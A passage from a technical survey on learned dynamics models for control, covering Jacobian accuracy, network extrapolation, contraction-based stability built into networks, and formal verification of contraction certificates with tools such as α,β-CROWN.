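In the sine example κ is 25, and the actual slope error of 0.5 is within the bound of 0.71. If κ were at most 1, the same prediction accuracy would limit the slope error to 0.14, and the model would correctly show that the cart is unstable. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires predictions four times as accurate.

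*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) derives a similar square-root bound. If a model's change over a distance √ε matches the plant's linear approximation to within ε, its Jacobian error is below √ε as ε goes to zero. The proof drops second-order terms, which is valid only if the curvature stays bounded. With ε = 0.01, the sine model meets the condition at x = 0, but its slope error is 0.5, five times √ε.

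Ordinary training does not bound the error in a learned model's Jacobian. *Open-DiffLoco* (2026), which uses a learned dynamics model to train four-legged robots to walk, acknowledges that in its own method a small mean squared prediction error bounds the Jacobian error only if curvature is also limited, and that this limit is an assumption. It suggests also training the model on Jacobians from the simulator.

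### Training on derivatives

Derivative data are much easier to get from a differentiable simulator than from a robot. One could estimate a slope by starting the robot at x + 0.01 and x − 0.01 and comparing the outcomes, but if each measurement is off by up to 0.001, the slope can be off by up to 0.1. Moving the starting points further apart reduces the effect of the noise but lets curvature distort the estimate more.

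With a simulator, each sample is rich. For a drone with six state variables and two inputs, one prediction supplies six numbers and one Jacobian supplies 48. Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva (2026), in *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples*, use this to choose a network's starting weights. Their network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit j has its own curve gⱼ instead of a fixed activation function. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the unit's input and output weights, the network's Jacobian is

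J(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ′(aⱼᵀx) bⱼaⱼᵀ.

The matrices bⱼaⱼᵀ are the same at every state, and only the slopes gⱼ′ vary. Stacking Jacobians from many states therefore gives a three-dimensional array that a standard tensor decomposition can split into the matrices and the slopes. Integrating the slopes then recovers the functions gⱼ.

Rochkoulets and colleagues measured the initial accuracy of such models and the rewards an MPC agent earned with them. With few samples, their method did better than both random starting weights and pretraining on predictions. It matched or beat Sobolev training, which fits values and derivatives together by gradient descent. But all these derivatives describe the simulator, so if its friction is wrong, the learned Jacobian will be too.

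Trajectories also contain some derivative information. Along a path of dx/dt = f(x), the velocity changes at the rate J(x)f(x), so a model that matches the velocity all along the path must also match the Jacobian's effect in the direction of travel. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) trains models to match velocities, without Jacobian data. In three test cases, the Jacobian's test error was 3 to 9 times lower than with methods that fit the trajectories themselves. But each path shows the Jacobian's effect in only one direction at each state. Data from the two indistinguishable plants in the previous section, with p always at zero, would still contain no information about the Jacobian's column for p.

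The directions in which a model's Jacobian must be accurate depend on what the model is for. *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?* (2026) considers networks that replace numerical solvers for partial differential equations, such as those of fluid flow. If Δ is the difference between the model's Jacobian and the true one, and e is the error accumulated so far, then the wrong Jacobian adds Δe to the error at the next step, so only the effect of Δ in the direction of e matters. A training penalty that tests Δ in random directions therefore puts on average (D − 1)/D of its weight on directions perpendicular to e, where D is the number of state variables. With 1,000 variables, that is 99.9%. A feedback controller needs the Jacobian to be accurate in more directions, because disturbances may push the plant in many directions, and accuracy matters most along the unstable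 modes.

A different technique with a similar name, Jacobian regularisation, penalises large derivatives without comparing them with the plant's. *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) applied it to world models for locomotion and other tasks simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. The regularised model performed better than the ordinary model on perturbed images and under most of the changes in gravity between 9.8 and 1. Smaller derivatives make errors fade faster inside the model, which helps when the image encoder is inaccurate.

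For an unstable plant, though, the penalty biases the linearisation towards stability, which is dangerous. Suppose we fit a slope s to noiseless data from the cart, with states of mean square 1, by minimising (1.2 − s)² + 0.5s². This gives s = 0.8, so the model looks stable although the cart's true slope is 1.2, and this time the predictions are worse as well.

### How far a correct linearisation reaches

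Suppose now that the Jacobian is exactly right at one state x̄. As the plant moves away from x̄, its Jacobian changes, and a bound on curvature limits how fast. For a closed loop dx/dt = f(x) with Jacobian A(x), let L be a number such that

‖A(x) − A(x̄)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̄‖.

If the loop contracts at rate λ at x̄ in the ordinary Euclidean distance, then δᵀA(x̄)δ ≤ −λ‖δ‖² for every small displacement δ. At a state x at distance r from x̄,

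δᵀA(x)δ ≤ δᵀA(x̄)δ + ‖A(x) − A(x̄)‖·‖δ‖² ≤ −(λ − Lr)‖δ‖².

The guaranteed contraction rate falls from λ at x̄ to zero at r = λ/L. Beyond that radius, the linearisation at x̄ does not guarantee contraction.

No larger radius can be guaranteed from λ and L alone. The loop dx/dt = −x + x² has the Jacobian −1 + 2x, so at zero λ = 1 and L = 2. The radius is λ/L = 0.5, and contraction ends at x = 0.5. For other loops the radius can be very conservative. The loop dx/dt = −x − x³ contracts everywhere, but its curvature bound on the interval from −1 to 1 is 6, which gives a radius of only 0.17.

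If the learned Jacobian has an error of η at x̄, the radius falls to (λ − η)/L, where λ is now the model's rate and L is still the plant's constant. If the proof needs a constant metric M instead of ordinary distance, the radius is also divided by the factor √(m₂/m₁) from the tracking theorems. With λ = 1, η = 0.4, L = 2 and m₂/m₁ = 4, the radius is 0.15.

In discrete time the radius is (1 − ρ)/L. For the sine model at zero, with ρ = 0.7 and L = 25, this is 0.012. A designer can compute the radius from the model alone, and a value this small is a warning. If the linearisation is valid only within 0.012 and the model's predictions may be off by 0.01, the slope is of little use.

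### Bounding the Jacobian over a whole set

Curvature bounds use one number for all directions and states. Bounding each entry of the Jacobian over a box of states is sharper. Interval analysis does this automatically by passing ranges instead of numbers through each operation in a formula or network. For the sine model on the box from −0.07 to 0.07, the slope ranges from 0.7 to 1.7, so the model is not contracting there. Evaluating the slope only at zero would miss this. A single point with a slope above 1 rules out contraction on the box, but checks at separate points alone cannot prove contraction, because the slope may exceed 1 between them.

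Bullo, Coogan and colleagues explain in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* why such bounds are enough for a proof. If a set of matrices contains every Jacobian of F on a convex region, then for any two states x and x′ in the region, F(x) − F(x′) equals x − x′ multiplied by some matrix in the set's convex hull. So if every matrix in the set shrinks gaps at a rate of at least c, the nonlinear system also shrinks the gap between two trajectories at a rate of at least c while both stay in the region.

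In tracking, one of the two trajectories is known. *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) introduced the mixed-Jacobian method, which uses this knowledge to get tighter bounds. The method moves from the known state x′ to x one coordinate at a time, rather than along a straight line. With two state variables, it first moves from (x₁′, x₂′) to (x₁, x₂′), then to (x₁, x₂). During the first move, x₂ stays at its known value, so the first column of the Jacobian needs to be bounded only at that value of x₂. The second column needs a bound over the whole box. In general, column j lets the first j coordinates vary and fixes the rest at the reference.

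The smooth example from the first section shows the gain:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁² − x₂

Take the origin as the reference and a square box with coordinates between −r and r. The table gives the range of each entry.

| Entry of the Jacobian | Ordinary interval bound | Mixed bound |
|---|---|---|
| ∂f₁/∂x₁ = −1 + x₂ | −1 − r to −1 + r | −1 |
| ∂f₁/∂x₂ = x₁ | −r to r | −r to r |
| ∂f₂/∂x₁ = −2x₁ | −2r to 2r | −2r to 2r |
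| ∂f₂/∂x₂ = −1 | −1 | −1 |

In ordinary distance, the first set of matrices shrinks all gaps only if r is below 0.48, while the second does so up to r = 0.67. However, the mixed bound proves only that trajectories approach the reference, not that they approach each other. The method is still conservative here, since this system's distance to the origin shrinks from every starting point.

Bullo and colleagues apply the method to a robot arm that rotates and extends. They compute regions that must contain all trajectories starting near a simulated one, and the mixed bounds give significantly smaller regions than ordinary Jacobian bounds.

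These methods cover every state in the box, which solves the problem of distance from the point of linearisation. For a learned model, however, they bound the model's Jacobian, and whether the plant's Jacobian lies in the same range depends on how far the box extends from the training data.

### What networks do beyond their data

Far from the data, the shape of the learned function depends largely on the network's architecture. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a network of ReLUs, the input to each first-layer unit changes linearly along a ray (a straight line extending forever in one direction), so it changes sign at most once. After the last such change, the inputs to the second layer are also linear, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Beyond some distance, no unit switches on or off. The network is then affine (a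 constant plus a linear function) along the ray, and its Jacobian is constant, except on rays that run exactly along the border between two pieces.

Saturating units, such as tanh units, level off for large positive and negative inputs. Along a generic ray, the input to every first-layer unit goes to plus or minus infinity, so the slopes of these units go to zero, and so does the network's Jacobian. If the network predicts the next state directly, A tends to zero and the model looks extremely contracting. If it predicts the change in the state, which the model then adds to the current state, A tends to the identity matrix and the distance between neighbouring trajectories stays constant.

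A frictionless pendulum illustrates the differences. Let φ be the angle from the hanging position, counted without resetting after a full turn, and let the pendulum be about 9.8 metres long, so that d²φ/dt² = −sin φ with time in seconds. The slope of the right-hand side is −cos φ, which is −1 whenever the pendulum hangs and +1 whenever it is upright, however many turns it has made. Suppose the training data cover swings of up to one radian. The slope at the edge of the data is then −0.54, and the table uses this value as the assumed slope of the ReLU network everywhere outside the data.

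| Model | Jacobian far from the data | Largest eigenvalue size at an upright position, per 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| True pendulum | Keeps alternating | 1.105 |
| ReLU network | Frozen | 1 |
| Saturating network that predicts the next state | Tends to zero | Near 0 |
| Saturating network that predicts the change | Tends to the identity | Near 1 |

None of the three networks has the unstable mode that a controller must correct to keep the pendulum upright. The ReLU model also predicts a strong pull back toward the hanging position, with an acceleration of about −2.0 at the first upright position, where the true value is zero. In saturating networks, if the action enters through the same units, the derivative with respect to the action vanishes too, so no action has any effect in the model.

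Feeding the network cos φ and sin φ instead of φ removes the problem of repeated turns, but it adds no information about how the system behaves near the upright position if the training data contain no states there.

By about 2020, theorists had shown that ReLU networks extrapolate linearly, and newer designs can do the same. Rochkoulets and colleagues, for example, learn the shape of each activation function but continue each curve as a straight line outside the sampled range, so the network's Jacobian also becomes constant there.

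Measurements from 2026 complicate the idea that Jacobians simply get worse with distance from the training conditions. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) studied Lorenz 96, a chaotic toy model of the atmosphere whose variables form a ring. A constant F, the forcing, drives the system and makes it more chaotic as it increases. The experiment trained models at F = 10 or F = 20 and compared their derivatives with the exact ones on 20,000 states from the true trajectory at each forcing. One would expect the errors of the second group to grow as F falls from 20 to 10. Instead, relative errors in the first and second derivatives generally increased with F for both groups, whichever forcing the models had seen. (The results for F = 10 come from a single training run, and those for F = 20 from three.)

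One possible explanation is that stronger forcing produces larger swings, so the training data at F = 20 already include most of the states that occur at F = 10. If so, a difference in operating conditions is a poor measure of distance from the data. This is a reason to measure distances between states in methods that keep a plant in a trusted domain around its data.

### Fitting models whose trajectories can be stabilised

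When data are scarce, a designer can still require that feedback be able to stabilise the learned model. Singh, Sindhwani and colleagues (2019) do this in *Learning Stabilizable Dynamical Systems via Control Contraction Metrics* by fitting the dynamics f and B together with a metric. They minimise the usual squared prediction error, subject to Manchester and Slotine's condition that deviations the input cannot affect must shrink on their own.

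Singh and colleagues can impose this condition at states without data because checking it does not require measuring what the plant does there. Their simulations used about 2,400 states, of which between 100 and 1,000 came from the training set. The condition multiplies the unknown dynamics by the unknown metric, so the algorithm alternates between two convex problems, improving the dynamics with the metric fixed and then the metric with the dynamics fixed. To save time, it works with a small set of states, adding those that violate the condition and dropping those that satisfy it comfortably.

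They tested the method on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two inputs. From each of 120 starting states, a planner used the learned model to find a path to a stable hover, and an LQR controller designed from the same model had to follow it on the true dynamics. Without feedback, every flight crashed. The comparison included a model fitted by plain least squares and one fitted by ridge regression, which also penalises large coefficients. *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization* (2019), the extended version of the study, reports these average prediction errors on 2,000 held-out samples:

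| Training samples | Least squares | Ridge regression | Stabilisable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.072 | 0.380 | 0.342 |
| 250 | 0.088 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.146 | 0.138 |

The least-squares model predicted best at every sample size, but it produced several unstable flights with 100, 500 and 1,000 samples. The ridge and stabilisable models had almost the same prediction errors, but their flights were very different. With 100 samples, the ridge model produced many unstable flights. The stabilisable model produced none in the extended version of the study and one in the first version, when the drone left its path without crashing. With 250 samples and a starting bank angle of 40°, the drone lost control following the ridge model's path but reached the hover following the stabilisable model's path.

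Held-out prediction error was therefore a poor guide to which model would work in flight. Singh and colleagues also warn against using it to tune the ridge penalty, because the results were extremely sensitive to that penalty. The experiment does not isolate the Jacobian as the cause, because each model was also used to plan its own paths, and a planner may pick paths through states where the model's errors make them look better than they are.

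Flights with a real drone, which a separate controller kept in a vertical plane, gave a similar result. With 150 training samples, the drone using the ridge model became unstable and crashed after 14 seconds. With the stabilisable model, it grazed the ground once but completed the 30-second figure of eight. Up to the time of the crash, the root-mean-square position error was 0.43 metres for the ridge model and 0.21 metres for the stabilisable model. With 1,000 samples, the stabilisable model no longer had an advantage, and the errors were 0.15 metres for ridge regression and 0.17 metres for the stabilisable model.

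The method gives no guarantee for the plant. The algorithm enforces the condition only at sampled states, and in the simulations the final models violated it at 0.7% to 1% of held-out states. Even a model that satisfied the condition everywhere could be stabilisable but wrong. In the sine model of the cart, for example, the input acts directly on the only state variable, so it can affect every direction, and the condition holds whether the slope is 0.7 or 1.2. But unlike a penalty on the size of the Jacobian, the condition does not push the slope down.

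## Stability built into a network or proved for it after training

Singh and colleagues' models could still violate the stability condition at states between the sampled ones. A designer can close such gaps either by choosing a network whose structure guarantees contraction for any weights that training produces, or by training an ordinary network and then using a program to prove that the contraction inequality holds for every state in a region.

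### Networks that contract for any weights

Consider a recurrent cell, a small network that updates its own state x from an input u at each step:

x(t+1) = tanh(Wx(t) + Bu(t) + b)

The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so the cell's Jacobian is W with each row multiplied by a number in that range. The cell therefore contracts by the factor ρ if ‖W‖ ≤ ρ < 1. Gradient descent could push W past this limit. To prevent that, the designer trains a different matrix V, without any restriction, and computes

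W = ρV(I + VᵀV)^(−1/2).

If σ is a singular value of V (one of the factors by which V stretches its principal directions), the corresponding singular value of W is ρσ/√(1 + σ²), which is always below ρ. With ρ = 0.9, a singular value of 3 becomes 0.85. Every V gives a contracting cell, so ordinary training needs no further checks. Engineers call this construction a direct parameterisation.

This version excludes many stable cells because it measures gaps by Euclidean distance. For example, if the rows of W are (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), its norm is 2.1. Weighting gaps in the second state variable ten times as heavily reduces the norm to 0.61, so the cell contracts under the metric diag(1, 100).

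Recurrent equilibrium networks, which Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester introduced in 2021, learn such a metric along with the weights. Leaving out constant terms, the model is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁w(t) + B₂u(t), with w = σ(C₁x + D₁w + D₂u),

where σ now stands for units whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. Since w appears on both sides, the network solves an equation at each step. With a single unit, for example, w = ReLU(1 − 0.5w) has the solution w = 2/3. The requirements that this equation has one solution and that the network contracts fit into a single condition, that a certain matrix H is positive definite. The designer trains an unrestricted matrix X and sets H = XᵀX + εI, which is always positive definite. The blocks of H, together with some further unrestricted parameters, then determine the weights and the metric. Every stable linear system can be written in this form, so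 the built-in guarantee costs little flexibility when the system to be modelled is itself stable.

Neural contractive dynamical systems, published by Hadi Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues in 2024, generate robot motions in continuous time. A network outputs a matrix N(x), from which the method forms

J(x) = −(N(x)ᵀN(x) + εI).

If J were the Jacobian of the dynamics, all gaps would shrink at a rate of at least ε. The method obtains the velocity f(x) by integrating J along the straight line from a fixed state x₀ to x. However, the Jacobian of the resulting f equals J only if J is the Jacobian of some function, which the output of an unrestricted network generally is not. Take ε = 1, N = diag(x₂, 0), and the origin as both x₀ and the fixed point. Then J = −diag(1 + x₂², 1), and the integral gives

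dx₁/dt = −x₁(1 + x₂²/3), dx₂/dt = −x₂.

At (3, 3), some gaps between neighbouring trajectories grow at a rate of 0.85 in ordinary distance, even though J would shrink all of them. Every trajectory still approaches the origin at a rate of at least 1. In general, if x₀ is a fixed point, the integral guarantees that trajectories approach it, but neighbouring trajectories may separate on the way.

A learned change of coordinates can expand the range of dynamics that either type of network can represent. If z = φ(x) contracts in ordinary distance, then x contracts under a metric that φ determines. Sean Jaffe and colleagues combined built-in contraction with such coordinate changes in 2024, as Preciado (2026) notes in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*.

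### What built-in stability means for the plant

All these guarantees apply to the network's own dynamics. A contracting world model's trajectories converge whether or not the plant's do. Such a model cannot reproduce the cart's slope of 1.2 at the mark, however much data it is trained on.

If the network is a controller, feedback through the plant can destabilise the pair. Suppose the controller has a memory c, with

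c(t+1) = 0.5c(t) + x(t), u(t) = −kc(t).

When the controller runs on its own, the difference between any two memory states halves at each step, whatever the value of k. When it is connected to the cart, the closed loop is stable only if k is between 0.1 and 0.4. With a smaller k, the corrections are too weak to hold the cart, and with a larger k, the delayed corrections overshoot by more each time.

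If the plant also contracts by itself, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the closed loop is incrementally stable when the product of the plant's and controller's gains is below 1. A system's gain is the largest ratio between a gap in its output and the gap in its input that caused it. The theorem doesn't apply to the cart, whose gaps grow without feedback.

A designer with an exact model of an unstable plant can also use the Youla parameterisation, which control engineers have known since the 1970s. Let the cart's input be u = −0.7x + q, where q is the output of a contracting network whose only input is the latest prediction error, x(t) − 1.2x(t−1) − u(t−1). With an exact model, this error equals the last disturbance and does not depend on q, so there is no feedback loop through the network. Bounded disturbances then produce a bounded q for any network weights, and the term −0.7x keeps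 the cart stable. But if the cart's coefficient is really 1.3, the prediction error also contains 0.1x(t−1). This creates a feedback loop through the network, and a network with a large gain can make that loop unstable.

### Learning a controller and a metric together

*Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric* (Sun, Jha and Fan, 2020) jointly trains two networks, one for the controller and one for the contraction metric, using ordinary networks rather than restricted ones. The method requires the plant's equations. Each of the 130,000 training samples consists of a state, a reference state and a reference input. The loss penalises violations of the contraction inequality at these samples, so training needs no simulated trajectories. The controller's formula makes it apply exactly the reference input when the plant is at the reference state.

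With this loss alone, the inequality held at only about 1% of the points. Adding Manchester and Slotine's conditions for a control contraction metric as extra penalties raised the figure to nearly 100%. In simulations of a drone with six state variables, the controller had a lower total tracking error than reinforcement learning, MPC and an older contraction method that searches for polynomial metrics. It computed each input in 0.4 milliseconds, while the MPC software took about two seconds.

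To turn success at sampled points into a proof, let h(x) be the largest eigenvalue of

dM/dt + MA + AᵀM + 2λM,

which must not be positive at any state. If h has Lipschitz constant L and every state lies within distance τ of a checked point, it is enough that h ≤ −Lτ at the checked points. Sun and colleagues derive L from bounds on the plant, the controller and the metric. Their formula multiplies these bounds together, so L is usually far above the actual slope of h.

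Sun and colleagues carried out this check for a simple car whose four state variables are its two position coordinates, heading and speed. With a rate of 0.1 per second and a difference of at most 0.1 from the reference in each variable, L came to 616.8. If h is at most −1 at the checked points, every state must lie within 1/616.8, or about 0.0016, of one of them. A regular grid that fine needs about 145 billion points to cover a four-dimensional cube of side 1, and this count leaves out the reference state and input, which the inequality also depends on. They acknowledge that the method usually needs a huge number of samples.

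The constant was also not fully proved, because one part of it, the limit on how fast dM/dt can vary, was the largest gradient found at 10,000 random points. If the gradient is larger elsewhere, the true L may exceed 616.8 and the conclusion may fail. The result is strong numerical evidence rather than a complete proof. As an alternative, the paper offers a probabilistic check on simulated tracking errors, which doesn't require the inequality to hold everywhere.

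### Checking a whole box of states at once

Bound propagation avoids the gaps between points by pushing an entire set of states through the network. Suppose a proof requires

F(x) = 1.5 + x − ReLU(x)

to be positive for every x from −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. Since x is at least −1 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, it gives F ≥ −0.5, which proves nothing. The true minimum is 0.5. The bound is too low because it combines x = −1 with ReLU(x) = 1, although ReLU(x) is 1 only at x = 1.

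Linear bounds retain the connection between the terms. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (x + 1)/2, so

F(x) ≥ 1.5 + x − (x + 1)/2 = 1 + x/2 ≥ 0.5.

A program works backwards from a deep network's output, replacing each nonlinear operation with linear bounds until it has a linear bound on the output in terms of the network's input. The minimum of that bound over a box of inputs is easy to find.

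When a bound is too loose, branch-and-bound splits the box and computes a new bound on each part. In the example, even interval arithmetic succeeds after a split at zero. On the left half ReLU(x) is 0, and on the right half x is at least 0, so F ≥ 0.5 on both halves.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and can process tens of thousands of boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, it usually starts with a quick search for a counterexample by gradient descent. If that finds nothing, it computes bounds for the whole box and splits the box only if those bounds are inconclusive. It can also bound Jacobians by treating the chain rule as further steps of the calculation. If it reaches the time limit before reaching a conclusion, it returns "unknown", and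 the property may still be true.

### Three verification results

In *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used α,β-CROWN to prove contraction for closed-loop systems with two state variables. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) handled systems with ten state variables using a different method. Preciado studied how learning and verification interact on smaller systems whose dynamics are fixed in advance.

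| Study | System | States | Certified region | Rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Three systems without a controller | 2 | 93% to 100% of the region already proved stable | Not given | 62 to 290 s for verification |
| Li and colleagues | Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 89% of the region already proved stable | Not given | 5.8 hours for verification |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone with a neural controller | 10 | Positions within 10 m, velocities within 5 m/s per axis, roll and pitch within 22.5° | 0.1 | 644 s for training and verification |
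| Preciado | Polynomial system, neural metric | 2 | Square from −2 to 2 | 0.4 | About 13 s per round of retraining |
| Preciado | Polynomial system, polynomial metric | 3 | Cube from −1 to 1 | 0.4 | About 10,000 boxes; time not given |
| Preciado | Two-machine power system, neural metric | 2 | Square from −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.05 | About 0.4 s for training and verification |

The times are not directly comparable because the computers and tasks differ. The drone's region also limits yaw to 90° either way and thrust to within a third of the value needed to hover.

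### Contraction without a Jacobian

A controller made of ReLUs has corners at which its Jacobian does not exist. Li and colleagues therefore compare pairs of nearby states directly. For every x in the region and every y within a small distance of x, they require

√[(f(x) − f(y))ᵀM(f(x))(f(x) − f(y))] ≤ ρ√[(x − y)ᵀM(x)(x − y)].

The proof for distant states connects them with a curve, as Lohmiller and Slotine's proof does. M is found by training a network on counterexamples from a fast gradient search, and α,β-CROWN is used only for the final proof.

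They compared these metrics with a constant metric taken from a quadratic Lyapunov function for each system. The constant metric covered between 14% and 34% of the stable region for the three systems without a controller, and a negligible share for the pendulum. This is a weak baseline, because nobody searched for the constant metric with the largest region.

The experiments prove that some contraction factor ρ below 1 exists but do not report its value, which a designer needs to calculate the error that a disturbance leaves. By the formula from the first section, this error can be ten times the effect of a single push if ρ is 0.9, and a thousand times if ρ is 0.999.

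### A drone with ten state variables

Harapanahalli and colleagues use the verification bound as the training loss, so the proof is complete when the loss reaches zero. They start with a region one-hundredth of the intended size and enlarge it each time the loss reaches zero. To tighten the bounds, they divide each region into 100 parts according to the drone's roll and pitch.

Two ideas make this feasible for ten states. The first is to write the contraction condition so that interval bounds lose less information. With a single state variable and M = Θ², two ways to write the condition at rate c are

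2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ′ + 2cΘ² ≤ 0 and 2Θ(Θ′ + Θ(J + c)) ≤ 0,

where J is the Jacobian and Θ′ is the rate of change of Θ. The two are algebraically identical. But if Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, Θ′ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1, with c = 0.5, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1.5 for the first expression and 0 for the second. Only the second bound proves contraction.

The other idea reduces the number of matrices to check. Bound propagation gives a range for each of the 100 entries of a ten-by-ten matrix, and the condition must hold for every matrix within these ranges. Testing all combinations of end points would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, or about 10³⁰. But for a given direction v, the worst matrix has entry (i, j) at the upper end of its range if vᵢ and vⱼ have the same sign, and at the lower end if they have opposite signs. This matrix depends only on the signs of v's ten components,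 so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks are enough.

The resulting controller is simple to run. For a reference state x′ and reference input u′, it applies

u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′,

where π is the learned policy. This takes two evaluations of a small network, whereas Manchester and Slotine's controller has to find a geodesic at every instant.

The certified tracking performance is modest. The metric lies between I and 50I, so the ratio √(m₂/m₁) may be as large as 7.1. The general bound therefore allows an error to grow sevenfold and, at a convergence rate of 0.1 per second, to take almost 20 seconds to return to its starting value. A constant disturbance of 0.1 could leave an error of up to 7.1, in a norm that mixes positions, speeds and angles. The drone tracked several paths well in simulation, which suggests that it performs much better than these bounds guarantee.

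### Valid metrics that fail the check

Preciado's method alternates between a learner, which proposes a metric, and a verifier, which either proves that it is valid or returns states where the check failed. The learner adds these states to its data and tries again. Computer scientists call this counterexample-guided synthesis. The method always rounds in the safe direction, so rounding errors cannot produce a false proof.

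The main test system is

dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁²,

with a required rate of 0.4 on the square from −2 to 2. The verifier uses a grid and a Lipschitz constant, but unlike Sun and colleagues, Preciado proves the constant. With a polynomial metric and a grid of 121 points per axis, 19 of 20 runs got stuck. Their metrics met the training requirement at every data point, so the loss was zero and training changed nothing, but the verifier demanded a larger margin.

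Raising the training requirement to match the verifier's did not help on this grid, and all 20 runs failed. The learner reached larger margins by making the metric vary more steeply, which raised the Lipschitz constant and therefore the margin needed for verification. With 2,001 points per axis, 19 of 20 runs succeeded under the raised requirement, usually after two rounds of retraining. All 20 succeeded on this finer grid under the original requirement, so the grid mattered more than the change to the learner.

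Replacing the polynomial metric with a small neural network made certification harder. Thirteen of 20 runs succeeded on a grid of 8,001 points per axis, or about 64 million points in total.

Yet this system needs neither a network nor a grid. With the constant metric M = diag(12, 1), the matrix in the contraction inequality is

[−14.4, 2x₁; 2x₁, −1.2],

where the semicolon separates the rows. It is negative definite if 14.4 × 1.2 = 17.28 exceeds 4x₁², which is at most 16 on the square. Preciado found this metric by hand after the experiments, along with another constant metric that covers the smallest region of the power system. He concludes that these successes do not demonstrate a need for neural metrics.

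The fixed matrix for the power system failed on the two larger squares, from −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.75 to 0.75. No neural metric passed on either square within the original limit on computation, and with eight times as many boxes, only two of 20 passed on the middle square. Returning counterexamples to the learner gave no advantage on the smallest square, where training on a fixed set of states also succeeded in all 20 runs. A designer would therefore do well to try a constant metric first, because it is easier to find and check.

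### From a fitted model to the true system

A verifier's proof applies to the equations it is given. One of Sun and colleagues' test models includes a network fitted to data from a real drone flying near the ground, and verifying a controller for this model would treat the fitted network as exact. Li and colleagues verify systems that advance in steps of 0.05 by Euler's method, which assumes a constant velocity during each step. A real pendulum's velocity changes during a step, so the model has some error even if its coefficients are perfect.

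Preciado derives how much model error a certificate can tolerate. Let the true system be dx/dt = f(x) + d(x), where f is the model, and let D be the Jacobian of the error d. In the true system, the matrix in the contraction inequality gains two contributions:

(change of M in the direction d) + (DᵀM + MD).

Suppose that the model meets the inequality with a margin η, so that the largest eigenvalue is at most −η. If ‖d‖ ≤ δ₀, ‖D‖ ≤ δ₁, M ≤ bI, and μ limits how fast M varies with the state, the true system also contracts at the required rate if

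η > μδ₀ + 2bδ₁.

With a constant metric, μ is zero and only the Jacobian error matters.

To test this, Preciado fitted a quadratic model to 300 noiseless measurements from 12 trajectories of the polynomial system above. He then learned a metric for the fitted model with a certified margin of 0.005. The error bounds for the model and its Jacobian were both about 0.0005. The Jacobian error used up 0.0041 of the margin, almost seven times as much as the 0.0006 used up by the model error, so the certificate transferred with 5% of its margin left.

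This calculation bounded the model's error at every state by using the true equations, which are not available for a real plant. The error in fitting the training data cannot replace that bound. It was only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but the velocities in those data were computed from differences between positions 0.02 apart in time, which introduced an error that the model also fitted. Preciado states that finite data alone do not give the required bounds. They also require an assumption, such as a known limit on the plant's curvature, or a statistical estimate.

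### Staying in the certified region

A system can satisfy the contraction inequality everywhere in a box and still have trajectories that leave the box. In Preciado's polynomial system, x₂ increases at rate 2 at the corner (2, 2), so a trajectory that starts there leaves the square at once and the certificate no longer applies to it.

Before looking for a metric, Li and colleagues verify a Lyapunov function and restrict their analysis to a set where it stays below a fixed level, so trajectories cannot leave the set. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes, so they give it a box containing the set and use it to prove that every state in the box either lies outside the set or satisfies the inequality.

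The certified square for the power system extends to 0.25 in each variable. Because the energy never increases, Preciado can guarantee that trajectories stay inside the square, but only if they start in a smaller region. At zero angle, this region includes speeds up to about 0.15. Every trajectory that starts in the smaller region converges to the equilibrium at the certified rate.

The drone has no such set, so Harapanahalli and colleagues instead require a tube around the reference to lie inside the certified region. For a drone hovering level in the middle of the region, the nearest boundary is the limit on roll and pitch, 0.39 radians away. Since errors may grow by a factor of 7.1 before they shrink, their simple estimate guarantees success only if the initial error is below 0.39/7.1, about 0.055. For an error in position alone, that is 5.5 centimetres, although the certified region is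 20 metres wide. The true tube may be larger, but finding it requires computing geodesics.

In simulations that started at random states throughout the region, some drones left it, but the controller brought them back and they converged to the reference. The authors suggest that the bounds are conservative. They leave to future work a proof that trajectories stay in the region. They also leave out limits on the inputs for now, so the current proof may rely on thrust changes or rotations too fast for a real drone.

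### More states, more boxes

The number of grid points needed for a proof grows quickly with the number of state variables. Extrapolating from the two-state system, Preciado estimates about 250,000 points for two variables, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4 × 10¹⁷ for six. These estimates assume that the ratio between the margin and the Lipschitz constant stays the same, which he has not tested in higher dimensions.

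Using boxes of different sizes takes less computation, because the verifier can split only the difficult parts. Preciado's adaptive method rechecked three of the two-state metrics with 47 to 121 boxes each, taking about a tenth of a second or less per metric, compared with about three seconds for the grid. With three state variables, however, nine of 20 runs reached the 12,000-box limit without a proof. The worst-case number of boxes still grows exponentially with the dimension.

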